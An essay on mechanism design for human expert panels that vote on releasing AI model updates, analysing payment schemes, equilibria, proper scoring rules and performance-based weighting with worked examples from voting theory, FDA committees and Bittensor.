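Amanatidis and colleagues state that the winner in any approximate equilibrium has at least half as much honest support as the best-supported update, provided the experts are semi-strategic and their outside stakes are too small to make them approve bad updates. They call the worst possible ratio between these two levels of support the price of anarchy, a standard term for what a group loses when its members each pursue their own interest.

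They also give an example that can come arbitrarily close to this limit. One expert, with a weight of 1.01, gives A exactly a 75% chance of being good and is sure that B is good. A colleague with a weight of 0.99 is sure that A is good and B is bad. Both would honestly approve A, giving it support of 2. But the first expert can withhold her approval from A and make B win with support of 1.01, which raises her expected fee from 0.25 to 1. Her colleague cannot outvote her, and loses no money because opposing B pays as much as approving A would have.

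To see why the general claim holds, suppose that everyone who thinks only a certain rival is good approves that rival. Everyone who thinks the winner is good will approve the winner, since this pays them more than opposing it. The winner's supporters must then have at least as much weight as the experts who think only the rival is good, or the rival would have won. The rival's honest support consists of these experts and those who think both are good. Neither group can outweigh the winner's supporters, so the rival can have at most twice the winner's honest support.

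The supposition about the rival's supporters can fail, as a case that the paper doesn't consider shows:

| Expert | Weight | Chance X is good | Chance Y is good | Honest vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 100% | 0% | X |
| Three colleagues | 1.1 each | 0% | 75% | Y |

Suppose Omar approves X and his colleagues approve nothing. X wins with a weight of 1, and each colleague expects a fee of 1 for opposing it. If one of them approved Y, Y would win by 1.1 to 1, but her expected fee would fall to 0.25, so none of them will. Omar already expects the highest possible fee, so this is an exact equilibrium. All four experts are semi-strategic, because each colleague votes dishonestly only on Y, and doing so strictly raises her payoff. X therefore wins with honest support of only 1, against 3.3 for Y, even though no expert has an outside stake.

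The winner therefore has less than a third of the best update's honest support, although the theorem states it should have at least half. With ten such colleagues, the ratio would be 11 to 1, so no fixed limit holds for panels of every size. The assumption that experts are semi-strategic ruled out the earlier equilibrium in which no colleague could change the result alone. It doesn't rule out this one, because each colleague could make Y win but would lose money by doing so.

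The error is in the part of the proof about experts who think the winner is bad and the rival is good. The conclusion that they approve the rival depends on the claim that withholding approval cannot raise their reward. But an earlier proof in the same paper allows for an expert who raises her reward by withholding approval from an acceptable update. This lets an update she opposes win, and she collects a′ if that update turns out to be bad.

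The case doesn't depend on extreme beliefs. A colleague who thinks X has a 10% chance of being good expects 0.9 from opposing it, so she doesn't approve Y even if she thinks Y is 96% likely to be good. In general, she does better by letting X win whenever her probability for X plus three times her probability for Y is less than 3.

Omar's panel also has a good equilibrium. If everyone votes honestly, Y wins by 3.3 to 1, and no colleague can change this alone. Semi-strategic experts who expected each other to be honest would vote honestly too. But the three colleagues would each earn four times as much in the bad equilibrium, and Omar would expect a fee of 1 in both. A conversation before the vote might be enough to move the panel to the bad equilibrium, without any bribes.

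Experts who care about the outcome would be harder to persuade. Suppose each colleague values the release of a good update, whichever it is, at g per unit of weight. She expects 0.25 + 0.75g if Y wins and 1 if X wins, because she is sure X is bad. She therefore approves Y if g is more than 1, which is the highest fee the panel pays. The danger is greatest when panel members care only about their fees.

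### Repairing the limit

For the limit of 2 to hold, an expert who thinks the winner is bad must approve any rival she thinks is good, even if making the rival win would lower her fee. A developer could try to ensure this by paying less for opposing a bad update. Reducing a′ while raising s keeps the approval bar at 75%. The third column below gives the estimates of Y at which one of Omar's colleagues, certain that X is bad, would still withhold her approval:

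| a′ | s | Estimates of Y at which she withholds approval | Factor for honest voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 75% to just under 100% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 75% to about 86% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 75% to about 77% | 40 |
| 0 | 3 | None | No limit |

With a′ = 0, a colleague who opposes X earns nothing. If she approves Y and makes it win, her expected fee is also zero if she puts Y at exactly 75%, and positive if she puts it higher. She therefore loses nothing by being honest, so a semi-strategic expert will approve Y. By the reasoning above, the limit of 2 then holds for every panel without outside stakes.

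The repair removes the other guarantee, because an honest expert can now have an expected fee of zero, so there is no limit on how many times more she could earn by voting strategically. The heavier expert in the two-person example would gain 1 by dropping A, instead of 0.75. The developer would also pay nothing to an expert who correctly opposed a bad update, so experts might put less effort into finding faults. If the GPT-4o testers with doubts about the update had sat on such a panel, voting against it could have saved them from a penalty but never earned them a fee.

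Even a small outside stake can bring the problem back. Suppose a′ = 0 and each of Omar's colleagues gives X a 10% chance of being good and has a stake of 1 in it. Each colleague expects 0.1 if X wins without her approval, but nothing if she approves Y, which she gives a 75% chance of being good, and Y wins. She will therefore withhold her approval from Y, and X can win again.

A developer could instead keep a′ = 1 and require the winner to have more than half of the total weight. If no update qualified, the developer would keep the current model and pay every expert 0.25 per unit of weight. An expert who voted honestly would still always receive at least 0.25, so an expert without an outside stake would never approve a bad winner in equilibrium. Any winner would have the honest support of more than half of the panel's weight, and no rival could have twice as much honest support.

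This would work on both of the earlier panels. X could not win with 1 out of 4.3, so Omar's colleagues would lose nothing by approving Y. Ines would still have no reason to drop B, since she would earn 0.25 either way. But the developer would have to keep the current model whenever no update won approval from more than half of the panel. Lena and Pavel could also still repeat their cycle, since A has 51 of the 100 units even at its lowest.

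### Support is not quality

Even where the limit of 2 holds, it applies only to honest support, which is the panel's opinion. The fees depend on the winner's actual quality, but the theorem does not limit how often a bad update wins.

Honest support also leaves out much of what the experts believe. It counts an estimate of 76% the same as one of 100%, and an estimate of 74% the same as zero, so an update that every expert puts at 74% has no honest support. Amanatidis and colleagues chose this measure because they doubt that experts could report exact probabilities consistently and because an average of such reports would be harder to explain to outsiders.

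The choice affects whether Ines's strategic vote counts as harmful. Her vote replaces B, which has honest support of 9, with A, which has 5. But her truncation improves the result if it is judged by the weighted average of the three experts' estimates, which gives A a 69% chance of being good and B 65%. On the other panel, if Omar is right about both updates, the equilibrium that breaks the limit leads to the release of the good one, and his three colleagues earn nothing for having opposed it.

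## How payment changes an expert's vote

On Omar's panel, three experts withheld approval from an update they thought good because they expected to earn more by opposing the winner. Approval-voting theory leaves out this motive. It assumes that voters care only about which option wins, so a voter who can't change the winner has no reason to prefer one ballot to another. A paid expert also cares how her ballot will be judged once the developer knows how the update turned out. On a large panel, where her vote is unlikely to change the winner, this may be her only reason to prefer one ballot to another. McLennan's argument about shared aims also fails here, because a correct vote pays only the expert who cast it, and a change that earns her more need not help anyone else.

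How much this matters depends on whether the developer pays each expert for voting correctly or gives all of them a share of the benefit from a good update.

### Rewards for a correct vote

Midjord, Barraquer and Valasek (2021), in *When Voters Like to be Right*, studied committees that choose between two options by majority vote. Every member gains if the committee decides correctly, and gains a little more if her own vote was correct. The personal reward, however small, can stop a large committee from using anything its members know privately, even though both rewards favour the truth.

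Suppose nine experts vote on whether to release an update. They all know from the developer's tests that it has an 80% chance of being good. Each also runs a private test, which is right 75% of the time. Releasing a bad update does as much harm as withholding a good one, so the approval bar is a 50% chance that the update is good. Because this update is already likely to be good, the best rule is to release it if at least four of the nine approve. If every expert votes according to her own test, the panel is right 95.9% of the time.

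Suppose the developer pays each expert 1 for a correct vote, and the experts care only about this payment. Out of 100 such updates, 20 good ones and 15 bad ones would fail an expert's test. An update that fails still has a 57% chance of being good, so the expert earns more on average by approving it. All nine experts therefore approve every update, whatever their tests show. The panel releases every bad update and is right only 80% of the time.

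Each of these experts votes honestly, since she believes that the update clears the bar, but the votes no longer reveal the test results. An expert who cared only about the panel's decision would oppose an update that failed her test, even though she thought it was probably good. Her vote changes the decision only if exactly three of the other eight experts approve. If those eight vote by their tests, the update has then failed six of the nine tests, including hers, and has only a 13% chance of being good. A panel with a shared aim relies on this useful kind of strategic voting, and paying for correct votes discourages it.

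Experts may care about the decision as well as the fee. After a failed test, an expert gives up 0.14 in expected pay if she opposes the update. In return, she gets a chance to correct the panel's decision, and this chance shrinks very quickly as the panel grows:

| Panel size | Approvals needed | Chance that her vote decides | How much a right decision must be worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 10% | 1.9 |
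| 25 | 12 | 0.7% | 28 |
| 101 | 50 | 1 in 15 million | 3 million |

The last column shows how much an expert must care about the panel's choice, in multiples of the fee for a correct vote, to still vote by her test if everyone else does. It is quite plausible that a conscientious expert on a panel of nine would care that much, but no expert on a panel of 101 could.

Midjord and colleagues used the same two probabilities in an example with simple majority voting, where a correct vote is worth half as much to a member as a correct decision. In small committees, members with unfavourable evidence sometimes vote against the more likely option, so the vote still uses some of their private information. At about 23 members, this stops abruptly and everyone votes for the more likely option. Offering a larger personal reward for a correct vote when most other members are wrong does not prevent this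 in large committees.

A developer could keep experts from approving updates that fail their tests by paying more for correctly opposing a bad update than for correctly approving a good one. In the example with nine experts, an update has a 57% chance of being good if it fails an expert's test and a 92% chance if it passes. To put the approval bar between these two figures, the developer must pay between 1.33 and 12 times as much for correct opposition. The 75% bar used earlier for the blockchain scheme would work here. But if 95% of updates were good, an update that failed would still have an 86% chance of being good, which is above the 75% bar, so all the experts would approve it. The developer would have to adjust the fees as its updates improved and would need to know roughly how reliable the experts' private evidence was.

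Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that if votes become public and members care even slightly about being seen to have voted correctly, voting by one's own evidence is the only equilibrium in a large enough committee, and the committee is then almost always right. But they assumed that each member's private evidence is strong enough to determine her choice if she were deciding alone. That assumption fails in the example, where an expert deciding alone would release the update even after a failed test. If only 60% of updates were good, a failed test would lower her estimate of the chance that the update is good to 33%, and paying for correct votes would make her vote according to the test.

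This kind of pay works when an expert's own findings can change her mind, but works badly when the developer's published results are so favourable that no single finding could outweigh them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o may have been such a case, since its testers had only vague doubts.

### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

A developer could ask each expert to forecast how well every update would do, rather than just vote yes or no, and pay more for more accurate forecasts. Robin Hanson proposed something similar in 1999, called *decision markets*. Traders forecast the result of each option in a separate market, the decision maker takes the option with the best forecast, and the markets for all the other options are cancelled.

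Othman and Sandholm pointed out in 2010 that this gives traders a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. She earns money by improving the forecast for whichever option the company chooses.

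If she corrects the solar forecast and says nothing false about wind, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she has not improved the wind forecast. She can earn more by also claiming that wind has no chance of making a profit. The company then chooses solar, and her correction earns her an expected 2/9 under the scoring rule in the example. Her lie does not reduce her payment, because the company never builds the wind farm. But it leads the company to choose the worse investment.

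An update panel has the same weakness if the developer releases only the winner. An expert who knows that her colleagues have overrated an update can profit from that knowledge only if the developer releases it. She therefore has a reason to talk down its rivals, even though she thinks one of them is better.

Chen and colleagues showed that the decision maker can remove this incentive by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. Suppose the company takes the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and multiplies the score by 20 when it takes the less likely one. The expert now expects to earn 2/9 from her correction to the solar forecast, whichever option has the better forecast. Her lie about wind would lower her expected score by 0.32, because the company might build the wind farm. Chen and colleagues compare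 the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students have no reason to neglect any question if each one might be marked and those less likely to be marked are worth more.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can reward honest forecasts about every option only if the decision maker sometimes takes an option it believes is worse. If there were ten candidate updates and each of the nine losers had a 1% chance of release, about one release in eleven would be an update that the panel had not chosen. Few developers would want to release a model they had doubts about to hundreds of millions of people to keep their advisers honest. A developer could reduce each loser's chance to one in a million, but it would then have to multiply some payments by a million.

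Competition between experts may remove the need to leave the choice partly to chance. Hudson showed in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) that experts can have a reason to report honestly even if the decision maker always takes the best-looking option, provided that one expert's gain is always another's loss. Two experts who give identical forecasts then both earn zero whichever option is chosen, so neither profits from steering the choice towards a predictable one. With more than two experts, one of the theorems covers only equilibria in which no group of experts could gain by changing their reports together. This condition is hard to meet on a panel whose members know each other.

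### A share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer considered a simpler arrangement, in which one expert recommends an option and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. If the expert is paid for forecasting the result accurately, she will prefer options whose results are easy to predict, including options that are certain to fail.

A share of the result avoids this. Suppose each share pays 1 if the released update is good and nothing if it is bad. The expert can buy shares at a price that rises steadily from 0 for the first sliver of a share to 1 for the last sliver of a whole one. If she thinks the update has a 90% chance of being good, she buys until the price reaches 0.90. She then owns 0.9 of a share, which cost her 0.405 and is worth 0.81 on average. The table compares her expected profit with what she would earn under the scoring rule from the solar and wind example,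 if she forecast honestly:

| Chance that the update she recommends is good | Expected pay for an accurate forecast | Expected profit from shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.405 |

If the developer pays for accurate predictions, the expert earns most by recommending an update that is almost sure to fail. If she holds shares instead, she earns most by recommending the best update, and the developer can infer her estimate from how many shares she buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some borderline cases, every payment rule that never rewards bad advice in this setting amounts to giving or selling the expert such shares.

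Their proof also shows that the payments can reward an expert for revealing how good she expects the recommended update to be overall, but not for revealing anything else about it. For example, they can't give her a strict incentive to report the chance of one particular failure, such as sycophancy, without also distorting her recommendation. A safety team might value that information more than the recommendation.

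With several experts, no expert can be allowed to profit when the chosen option does badly, unless the others have already supplied information that her report could not overturn. The blockchain scheme breaks this rule by paying experts who opposed a bad winner. A panel paid only in shares would therefore avoid the problem on Omar's panel. But it would not directly reward an expert for finding a serious fault, because she would gain only if her discovery led the panel to a better update.

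An expert whose information makes no difference to the decision still expects to gain from her shares, and the developer can't pay her in proportion to how much her report changed its mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each expert's share beforehand, based on the likely value of her kind of information. This requires judging the experts before they have done the work.

Shares give everyone on a weighted approval panel the same aim, but the experts can still disagree. Ines would still drop B to make A win, because she thinks A is more likely to be good, and Marek would still want B. But the shares give each of them a reason to listen to the other, because either would profit from learning they were wrong.

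The most serious weakness of shares is that they give experts on large panels little incentive to vote well, as the table of panel sizes shows. An expert receives her share of a good result whether she studied the update for a week or voted without opening it. On a panel of 25 where her vote decides the result 0.7% of the time, a share worth $10,000 gives her an expected gain of at most about $70 from voting well. If a developer divides a fixed sum among its experts, the incentive weakens in two ways as the panel grows, because each share gets smaller and each vote is less likely to matter. Shares are therefore much better suited to a panel of five than to one of a hundred, where paying for correct votes would at least give everyone a reason to form an opinion.

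### Questions with known answers

Many of these difficulties disappear if someone can check an expert's answer without acting on it. In *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015) designed payments for workers who label images and text for machine learning. Each question has one right answer, and a worker selects every option she thinks could be right. The employer randomly mixes in some questions whose answers are already known and bases the worker's bonus on those questions alone.

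The bonus starts at its maximum and falls by a fixed percentage for each wrong option the worker selects. If she leaves out the right answer on any question, she gets no bonus. Suppose there is one question with four options, a maximum bonus of $1 and a reduction of 10%. A worker who is sure that a picture shows either a cheetah or a leopard, and thinks both equally likely, earns 90 cents by selecting both. She would earn 50 cents on average by guessing one of them, and 73 cents by selecting all four options.

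No bonus can make every worker select exactly the options she thinks possible. If each extra option lowers her bonus, she will leave out one that she considers barely possible, but without that reduction she can select every option and lose nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Under that assumption, they proved that their scheme works and that every other working scheme pays more to someone who selects everything.

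They also gave a version that enforces a bar directly. Each selection costs the worker a fixed amount, for example 0.3, and the right answer earns 1, so she expects to gain from selecting an option only if she thinks it has more than a 30% chance of being right. If her estimates are 50%, 35% and 15%, she selects the first two. This is an honest approval ballot with a bar of 30%, and she has no reason to vote differently.

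Shah and colleagues ran three experiments, which they call preliminary, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked more than 200 workers in each experiment to identify languages, animals or textures, and paid them 10 cents plus a bonus under one of four schemes. More than 40% of all responses selected two or three options, so many workers used the approval format. Among workers who could select several options, answers under the new scheme differed from answers under a fixed bonus by a statistically significant amount in all three experiments. The test combined the number of options selected with whether the right one was among them, so it doesn't show how much more accurate the new scheme made people.

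The theory holds for these workers because their answers don't change whether a picture shows a cheetah. A worker can't influence which answers the employer checks, and her pay doesn't depend on other workers' ballots, so she has no reason to think about them. But on an update panel, the experts' votes determine which update gets tested, which caused both the misleading wind forecast and the bad equilibrium on Omar's panel.

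A developer could get some of this protection by asking experts questions that it can answer for every update, including those it rejects. For example, it could ask whether an update flatters users in a fixed set of conversations, then run those conversations on every update after the vote. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes paying an adviser based on how their recommendation scores against an outside result of this kind, whether or not the decision maker follows it, so the adviser gains nothing by influencing the decision. But the payment is only as good as the outside result, and an expert would have little reason to look for problems that the fixed conversations missed.

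### Drug committees and Bittensor validators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks expert committees to vote on questions about new drugs. In 2020, Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used records of these votes to estimate how much the members knew. According to Midjord and colleagues, a member's private information was wrong between 17.5% and 27.5% of the time. Before anyone considered private information, the chance that a drug was good ranged from 44% to 84%, depending on the type of drug.

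Judging by these figures, the collapse in the theory could happen on a real committee. A member with an unfavourable impression of a drug of the most promising type should still have given it a 53% to 67% chance of being good, so she would have voted for it if she cared mainly about voting correctly. With the least promising type, she would have followed her own impression. Some FDA committees also have around 23 members, the size at which private information stopped counting in the example from Midjord and colleagues. A committee that voted this way would appear to be herding, even if its members never looked at each other's votes.

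The calculation assumes that all impressions are equally strong, but real ones vary. A member who had found clear evidence of harm would probably vote against even a very promising drug. Some members may therefore have had a reason to suppress mild doubts, but the figures do not show that they did.

Bittensor, a blockchain network where people earn tokens for supplying and rating AI models, is a closer parallel to a paid update panel. Its *validators* score other participants' work, and each validator's influence depends on her stake, the tokens she or her backers have committed. The network pays her more the closer her scores are to the stake-weighted median, whether or not that median is right.

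Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed about 6.7 million daily records from March 2023 to February 2025, covering 37,642 validators and all 64 of the network's markets. Within markets, the correlation between validators' rewards and their stake was roughly 0.80 to 0.95. The correlation between reward and agreement with the median was only about 0.50. In the typical market, the top 1% of validators held about two-thirds of the validators' stake. Bittensor changed how it values its markets the day after the data end, so these figures may not describe the network today.

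If a validator can see other validators' scores, she can earn well by copying them without rating anything herself. Lui and Sun call this "weight copying", although they don't measure how common it is. They suggest that making pay depend more on agreement would discourage it. That seems doubtful, because someone who copies the median agrees with it almost perfectly. A validator who examines a model carefully and finds a fault that the large stakeholders have missed earns less.

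A developer that judged its experts by how often they sided with the majority would create the same incentive. Secret ballots would prevent direct copying, but experts could still guess how the most heavily weighted member would vote and vote the same way.

### Employees, contractors and outside assessors

Employees who own shares in the developer already have something like the arrangement that Oesterheld and Conitzer recommend. Oesterheld and Conitzer start from a firm that hires a consultant, and mention giving the consultant a fixed share of the firm as the obvious solution. This works if the decision maker wants to maximise the firm's value. But a flattering model might raise the share price by attracting users, at least for a while, so owning shares could lead employees to approve the kind of update that a safety panel exists to stop.

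Owning shares may also influence an expert's vote less than it appears to. Suppose an employee owns $500,000 in shares, and a bad release would lower their price by 0.2%. She would lose $1,000, but if her vote has a 10% chance of deciding the result, voting correctly saves her only $100 on average. A promotion for helping to build the winning update could easily be worth more to her.

Interests like this do the most damage when several panel members share them. Suppose a panel of nine decides by simple majority and each member has a private test that is right 75% of the time. If all nine vote by their tests, the panel releases 5% of bad updates. If three always approve, it releases 47%. Requiring seven approvals instead of five lowers this to 4%, and the panel still releases 83% of good updates. Midjord and colleagues proved that a suitable majority requirement can always cancel out such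 biases in a large committee, as long as members who follow their evidence outnumber those who vote against it. To set that requirement, the developer would have to know roughly how many members were biased and in which direction.

Someone outside the company could create a similar bias by bribing panel members. Midjord and colleagues cite Ernesto Dal Bó's 2007 work on bribing people to vote a particular way. On a large committee, even a small bribe can work because each member is almost certain that her vote won't change the decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes found that a decision maker who pays for forecasts can, with a large enough budget, make bribery too expensive for a rational outsider. This would be hard against a competitor with billions of dollars at stake.

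Contractors are closer to the crowd workers, because a developer can give them questions with known answers and they are unlikely to gain much from the release of any particular update. The results of Shah and colleagues should carry over fairly well to narrow tasks, such as deciding which of several faults a response contains, but less well to deciding whether to release a model, where there is no answer to check beforehand. Contractors also want to be hired again. If they think the developer prefers experts who approve its updates, they have the same reason to conform as a Bittensor validator, regardless of any terms about accuracy in their contract.

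Outside assessors such as METR and Transluce currently take no payment for this kind of work, so neither fees nor shares would influence their votes. But they have a professional interest in being right, and if their votes became public, this interest would act like a small payment for a correct vote, with the same mixed effects. An assessor with strong evidence of a fault would have good reason to vote against the update, but one with only a mild doubt would be safer approving an update that had passed all the developer's tests. Midjord and colleagues conclude that committees may decide better if nobody holds members responsible for their individual votes. A developer could act on this by publishing only the totals, but it would still need a private record of each expert's votes if it wanted to base her weight on how often she was right.

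## When weights follow past performance

A developer that records each expert's votes can use that record to set her weight. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (Haghtalab, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2017) argues that voters who supported good choices in the past should count for more than those who supported bad ones. One of its examples is a group of engineers deciding which prototype to develop. Older attempts to weight voters by merit used much cruder evidence. Sweden's 1866 system, for instance, gave especially wealthy voters as many as 5,000 votes each. A voting record is better evidence, and it could stop a developer from overrating its experts, as participants did in the delegation experiments.

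But an expert who knows about the record has a reason to vote with it in mind, because her vote affects both this release and her influence over later ones.

### A vote as an investment

Take the blockchain scheme with the fees that put the approval bar at 75%, and suppose the developer also raises an expert's weight by 5% after each correct vote on a winner and lowers it by 5% after each wrong one. Let F be the future fees she expects from each unit of weight. If she cannot change the winner and gives it a probability p of being good, she does better to approve it when

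p ≥ (3 + 0.1F) / (4 + 0.2F).

The bar stays at 75% if she expects no future fees and falls to 70% if F is 5. An expert who expects to earn 0.5 per unit on each of five updates a year for ten years has an F of about 25, which lowers the bar to 61%. The bar falls because all mistakes count equally in a simple record, so an expert who only wants to be right as often as possible should approve any winner she thinks is more likely to be good than bad.

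The developer can fix this by reducing an expert's weight more for a wrong approval than for a wrong opposition. If correct votes leave the weight unchanged, the reduction for a wrong approval should be T/(1 − T) times the reduction for a wrong opposition. For a bar of T = 75%, that is three times as large, for example 6% for a wrong approval and 2% for a wrong opposition.

Even with unequal penalties, an expert who can change the winner may still let a bad update win, because opposing a winner she is sure is bad is as safe for her record as for her fee. This weakens one repair to the payment scheme, in which the developer stops paying experts for correctly opposing a bad winner. That repair led Omar's colleagues to approve update Y. But if the developer also raises and lowers weights by 5% and F is 25, a colleague who is certain that X is bad will let it win unless she thinks Y has at least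 an 85% chance of being good.

### The repeated update game

Amanatidis and colleagues extended their scheme to a series of votes. Every expert starts with a weight of 0.5, which then moves towards the share of her predictions that were correct. Early records fluctuate a lot, so a cap limits how much a weight can change in one round. With a cap of 5%, an expert who is right 90% of the time needs about 13 rounds to reach a weight of 0.9. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, that would take more than two years.

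Honest voting in every round is provably still an approximate equilibrium if the experts discount the future heavily enough. An expert's discount factor, γ, is how much she values a payment in the next round compared with the same payment now.

The proof compares two extremes. Take a bar of 75%, with a = a′ = 1 and no outside stakes. An honest expert expects at least 0.25 per unit of weight in each round, and at worst her weight falls by 5% every time. A strategic expert expects at most 1, and at best her weight rises by 5% every time. Her total payoff is therefore at most

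4 × (1 − 0.95γ) / (1 − 1.05γ)

times what she would get by being honest. The 4 is the limit for a single round, and the rest comes from the changing weights. If 1 + ε is the single-round limit, the theorem sets the limit for the repeated game at 1 + 3ε, which is 10 in this case. The expression stays below 10 only if γ is at most about 0.895.

The last step of the published proof contains a slip. It replaces (1 + ε)² with 1 + 3ε, which is valid only if ε is at most 1. The theorem's conditions rule out such an ε, because they would then require the approval bar to be both above and below 50%. In this example, (1 + ε)² is 16 and 1 + 3ε is 10. The theorem still holds, because it requires only a sufficiently small discount factor, and a smaller one than the proof uses lowers the limit to 10.

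More patient experts need a tighter cap. The table assumes five updates a year:

| Discount factor per update | Value now of 1 paid in a year | Largest cap that keeps the limit at 10 | Shortest time for a weight to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.895 | 0.57 | 5% | 3 years |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 2.3% | 6 years |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.43% | 32 years |

The last row is for an expert who discounts the future by about 5% a year, as an ordinary investor might. The theorem applies to her only if weights hardly change during a career. It therefore leaves out the experts who value their reputation most and so have the strongest reason to vote with their record in mind.

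These limits describe the worst case, so a patient expert may gain little in practice. But the proof can't show that the gain is small, because it relies only on the cap on weights. It would also hold if the developer raised the weight of experts who had been wrong.

Amanatidis and colleagues also conclude that in the best equilibrium of the repeated game, the winner has at least half as much honest support as the best-supported update. The error in their single-round proof doesn't affect this result, because when everyone votes honestly, the winner has the most honest support by definition. They give no such guarantee for the worst equilibrium, because a repeated game has many equilibria and some may lead to very poor choices.

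Another drawback of a cap is that an expert who has reached a weight of 0.9 still has more than half of that weight after 13 wrong votes in a row.

### Competing with the best expert

Haghtalab and colleagues set aside incentives across rounds and asked whether weights that follow past results lead to good choices. They measured this by *regret*, how much worse the choices did than following the best single expert in every round. A good weighting method should bring average regret per round towards zero.

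No fixed formula for the weights can guarantee this if the way votes are counted is also fixed. The proof is for ranked ballots but needs little change for approval ballots. Suppose that in every round, one expert approves only update A and the other n − 1 approve only update B. The formula sets the weights, and the weights determine the winner. Suppose also that the winner is always bad and the other update is good. The panel is then wrong in all R rounds, but at least one expert approves the good update each time, so the n experts together make at most n − 1 mistakes per round. The best expert therefore makes at most R(n − 1)/n mistakes in total, and the regret is at least R/n. With ten experts and 20 rounds, the panel releases at least two more bad updates than its best member would have.

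The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't mean the method will fail in practice, since real updates are unlikely to go wrong in such a perverse way. The difficulty arises because a tiny shift in weight can change the winner completely, and no formula can determine in advance which of the two outcomes is safe.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose a method that removes this difficulty through chance. In each round, the developer picks one expert at random, favoring those with better results so far, and gives her all the weight. The developer sees only how the update that was released turned out, so it divides each bad result by the chance it had given that expert, much as the company in the solar and wind example divided its payments. With ten experts and 20 rounds, each expert starts with a 10% chance. If the first release is bad, the chance of the expert who chose it drops to 2.4%.

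The expected regret over R rounds is then at most √(2Rn ln n):

| Rounds | Years at five updates a year | Limit on regret with ten experts | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 30 | No useful limit |
| 100 | 20 | 68 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 679 | 7% |

For 20 updates, the limit on regret exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. Even if the developer could learn how every losing update would have turned out, the same proof would only limit regret to about 9.6 in 20 rounds. The method may do much better than its guarantee, but no developer releases updates often enough to rely on the guarantee. The panel's members must also stay the same throughout, although the updates can change.

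The developer could set the weights deterministically and randomize the count. It would pick an expert with probability proportional to her weight and release an update she approves. If each expert names one favourite, this lottery gives experts no reason to vote strategically in a single round. But the regret result takes the votes as given, so it doesn't cover an expert who votes to gain weight in later rounds.

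Matching the best expert may also be too modest a goal. In *Online Mixture of Experts*, Liu and Etesami point out that a majority vote can beat the best single expert, as in the jury theorem. They designed methods that learn the best committee or the best voting weights, and used them to combine answers from several language models. These language models do not vote strategically, but human experts might.

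### Learning rules that keep forecasters honest

*Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) asks how to update experts' weights when the experts want influence. Its example is FiveThirtyEight, a website that forecast elections by combining polls and gave more weight to pollsters with better records. Pollsters could lose business over a low rating, so they had a reason to care how the site measured their errors.

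Suppose an expert thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, and loses weight in proportion to the gap between her forecast and the result. Her expected error is 0.42 if she says 70% but 0.30 if she says 100%, so she exaggerates. If the developer squares the error instead, her expected penalty is 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that a rule for updating weights keeps such experts honest if it works like a proper scoring rule.

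How well a learning rule handles strategic experts depends on the error measure. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that when the developer's losses depend on the simple gap between forecast and outcome, no natural learning rule can bring average regret to zero with experts who want weight, though standard rules can with honest experts. Their best rule's long-run expected loss is at most 2.62 times that of the best expert.

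Like a proper scoring rule, the three-to-one penalty makes honest approval the expert's best strategy, as long as she cares about her own weight and can't change the winner.

However, influence usually depends on an expert's share of the total weight, which gives experts another incentive to misreport. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that, under a standard rule for updating weights, this incentive remains even when experts are scored by squared error. Suppose one expert believes an event has a 50% chance and all the others say it won't happen. If it does happen, the others lose a lot of weight, so any weight she keeps is a larger share of the total. She can therefore raise her expected share by saying slightly more than 50%. The gain can be tiny. With three experts and a rule that halves the weight of anyone who is completely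 wrong, her best forecast is about 53%, which raises her expected share from 38.55% to 38.57%.

Freeman and colleagues removed the incentive by comparing each expert with the panel's average:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (her loss − the panel's weighted average loss)).

The number η sets how fast the shares change. The shares always add up to 100%, and an expert's new share falls linearly with her own loss, so she maximises her expected share by minimising her expected loss. In the first example, update B wins with the approval of Ines and Marek. Let η be 0.1, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong approval, 1/3 for a wrong opposition and 0 for a correct vote. If B turns out to be bad, Ines's share falls from 41.7% to 40.6% and Ruth's rises from 25% to 26.9%. If B is good, Ruth's share falls to 24.4%.

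This rule has a regret of at most 2√(R ln n). Freeman and colleagues tested it on forecasts of 267 American football games per season, and it did almost as well as the standard rule it resembles. They gave both rules the same forecasts, so the test left out this rule's benefit of discouraging false forecasts.

A panel vote can change which update the developer releases, whereas a football forecast doesn't change who plays. Ines expects her share to stay at 41.7% if B wins, because she thinks everyone's vote on B carries the same expected loss. She expects it to rise to 42.2% if she drops B and A wins. The honest learning rule therefore gives her the same reason to truncate as the fee did.

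Freeman and colleagues' rule also relies on experts looking only one round ahead. An expert who cares about later rounds can sometimes gain by misreporting, though the gains in their examples are very small. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), another standard rule keeps forward-looking experts approximately honest, meaning that they never gain from large misreports, and the size of misreport that might benefit them shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

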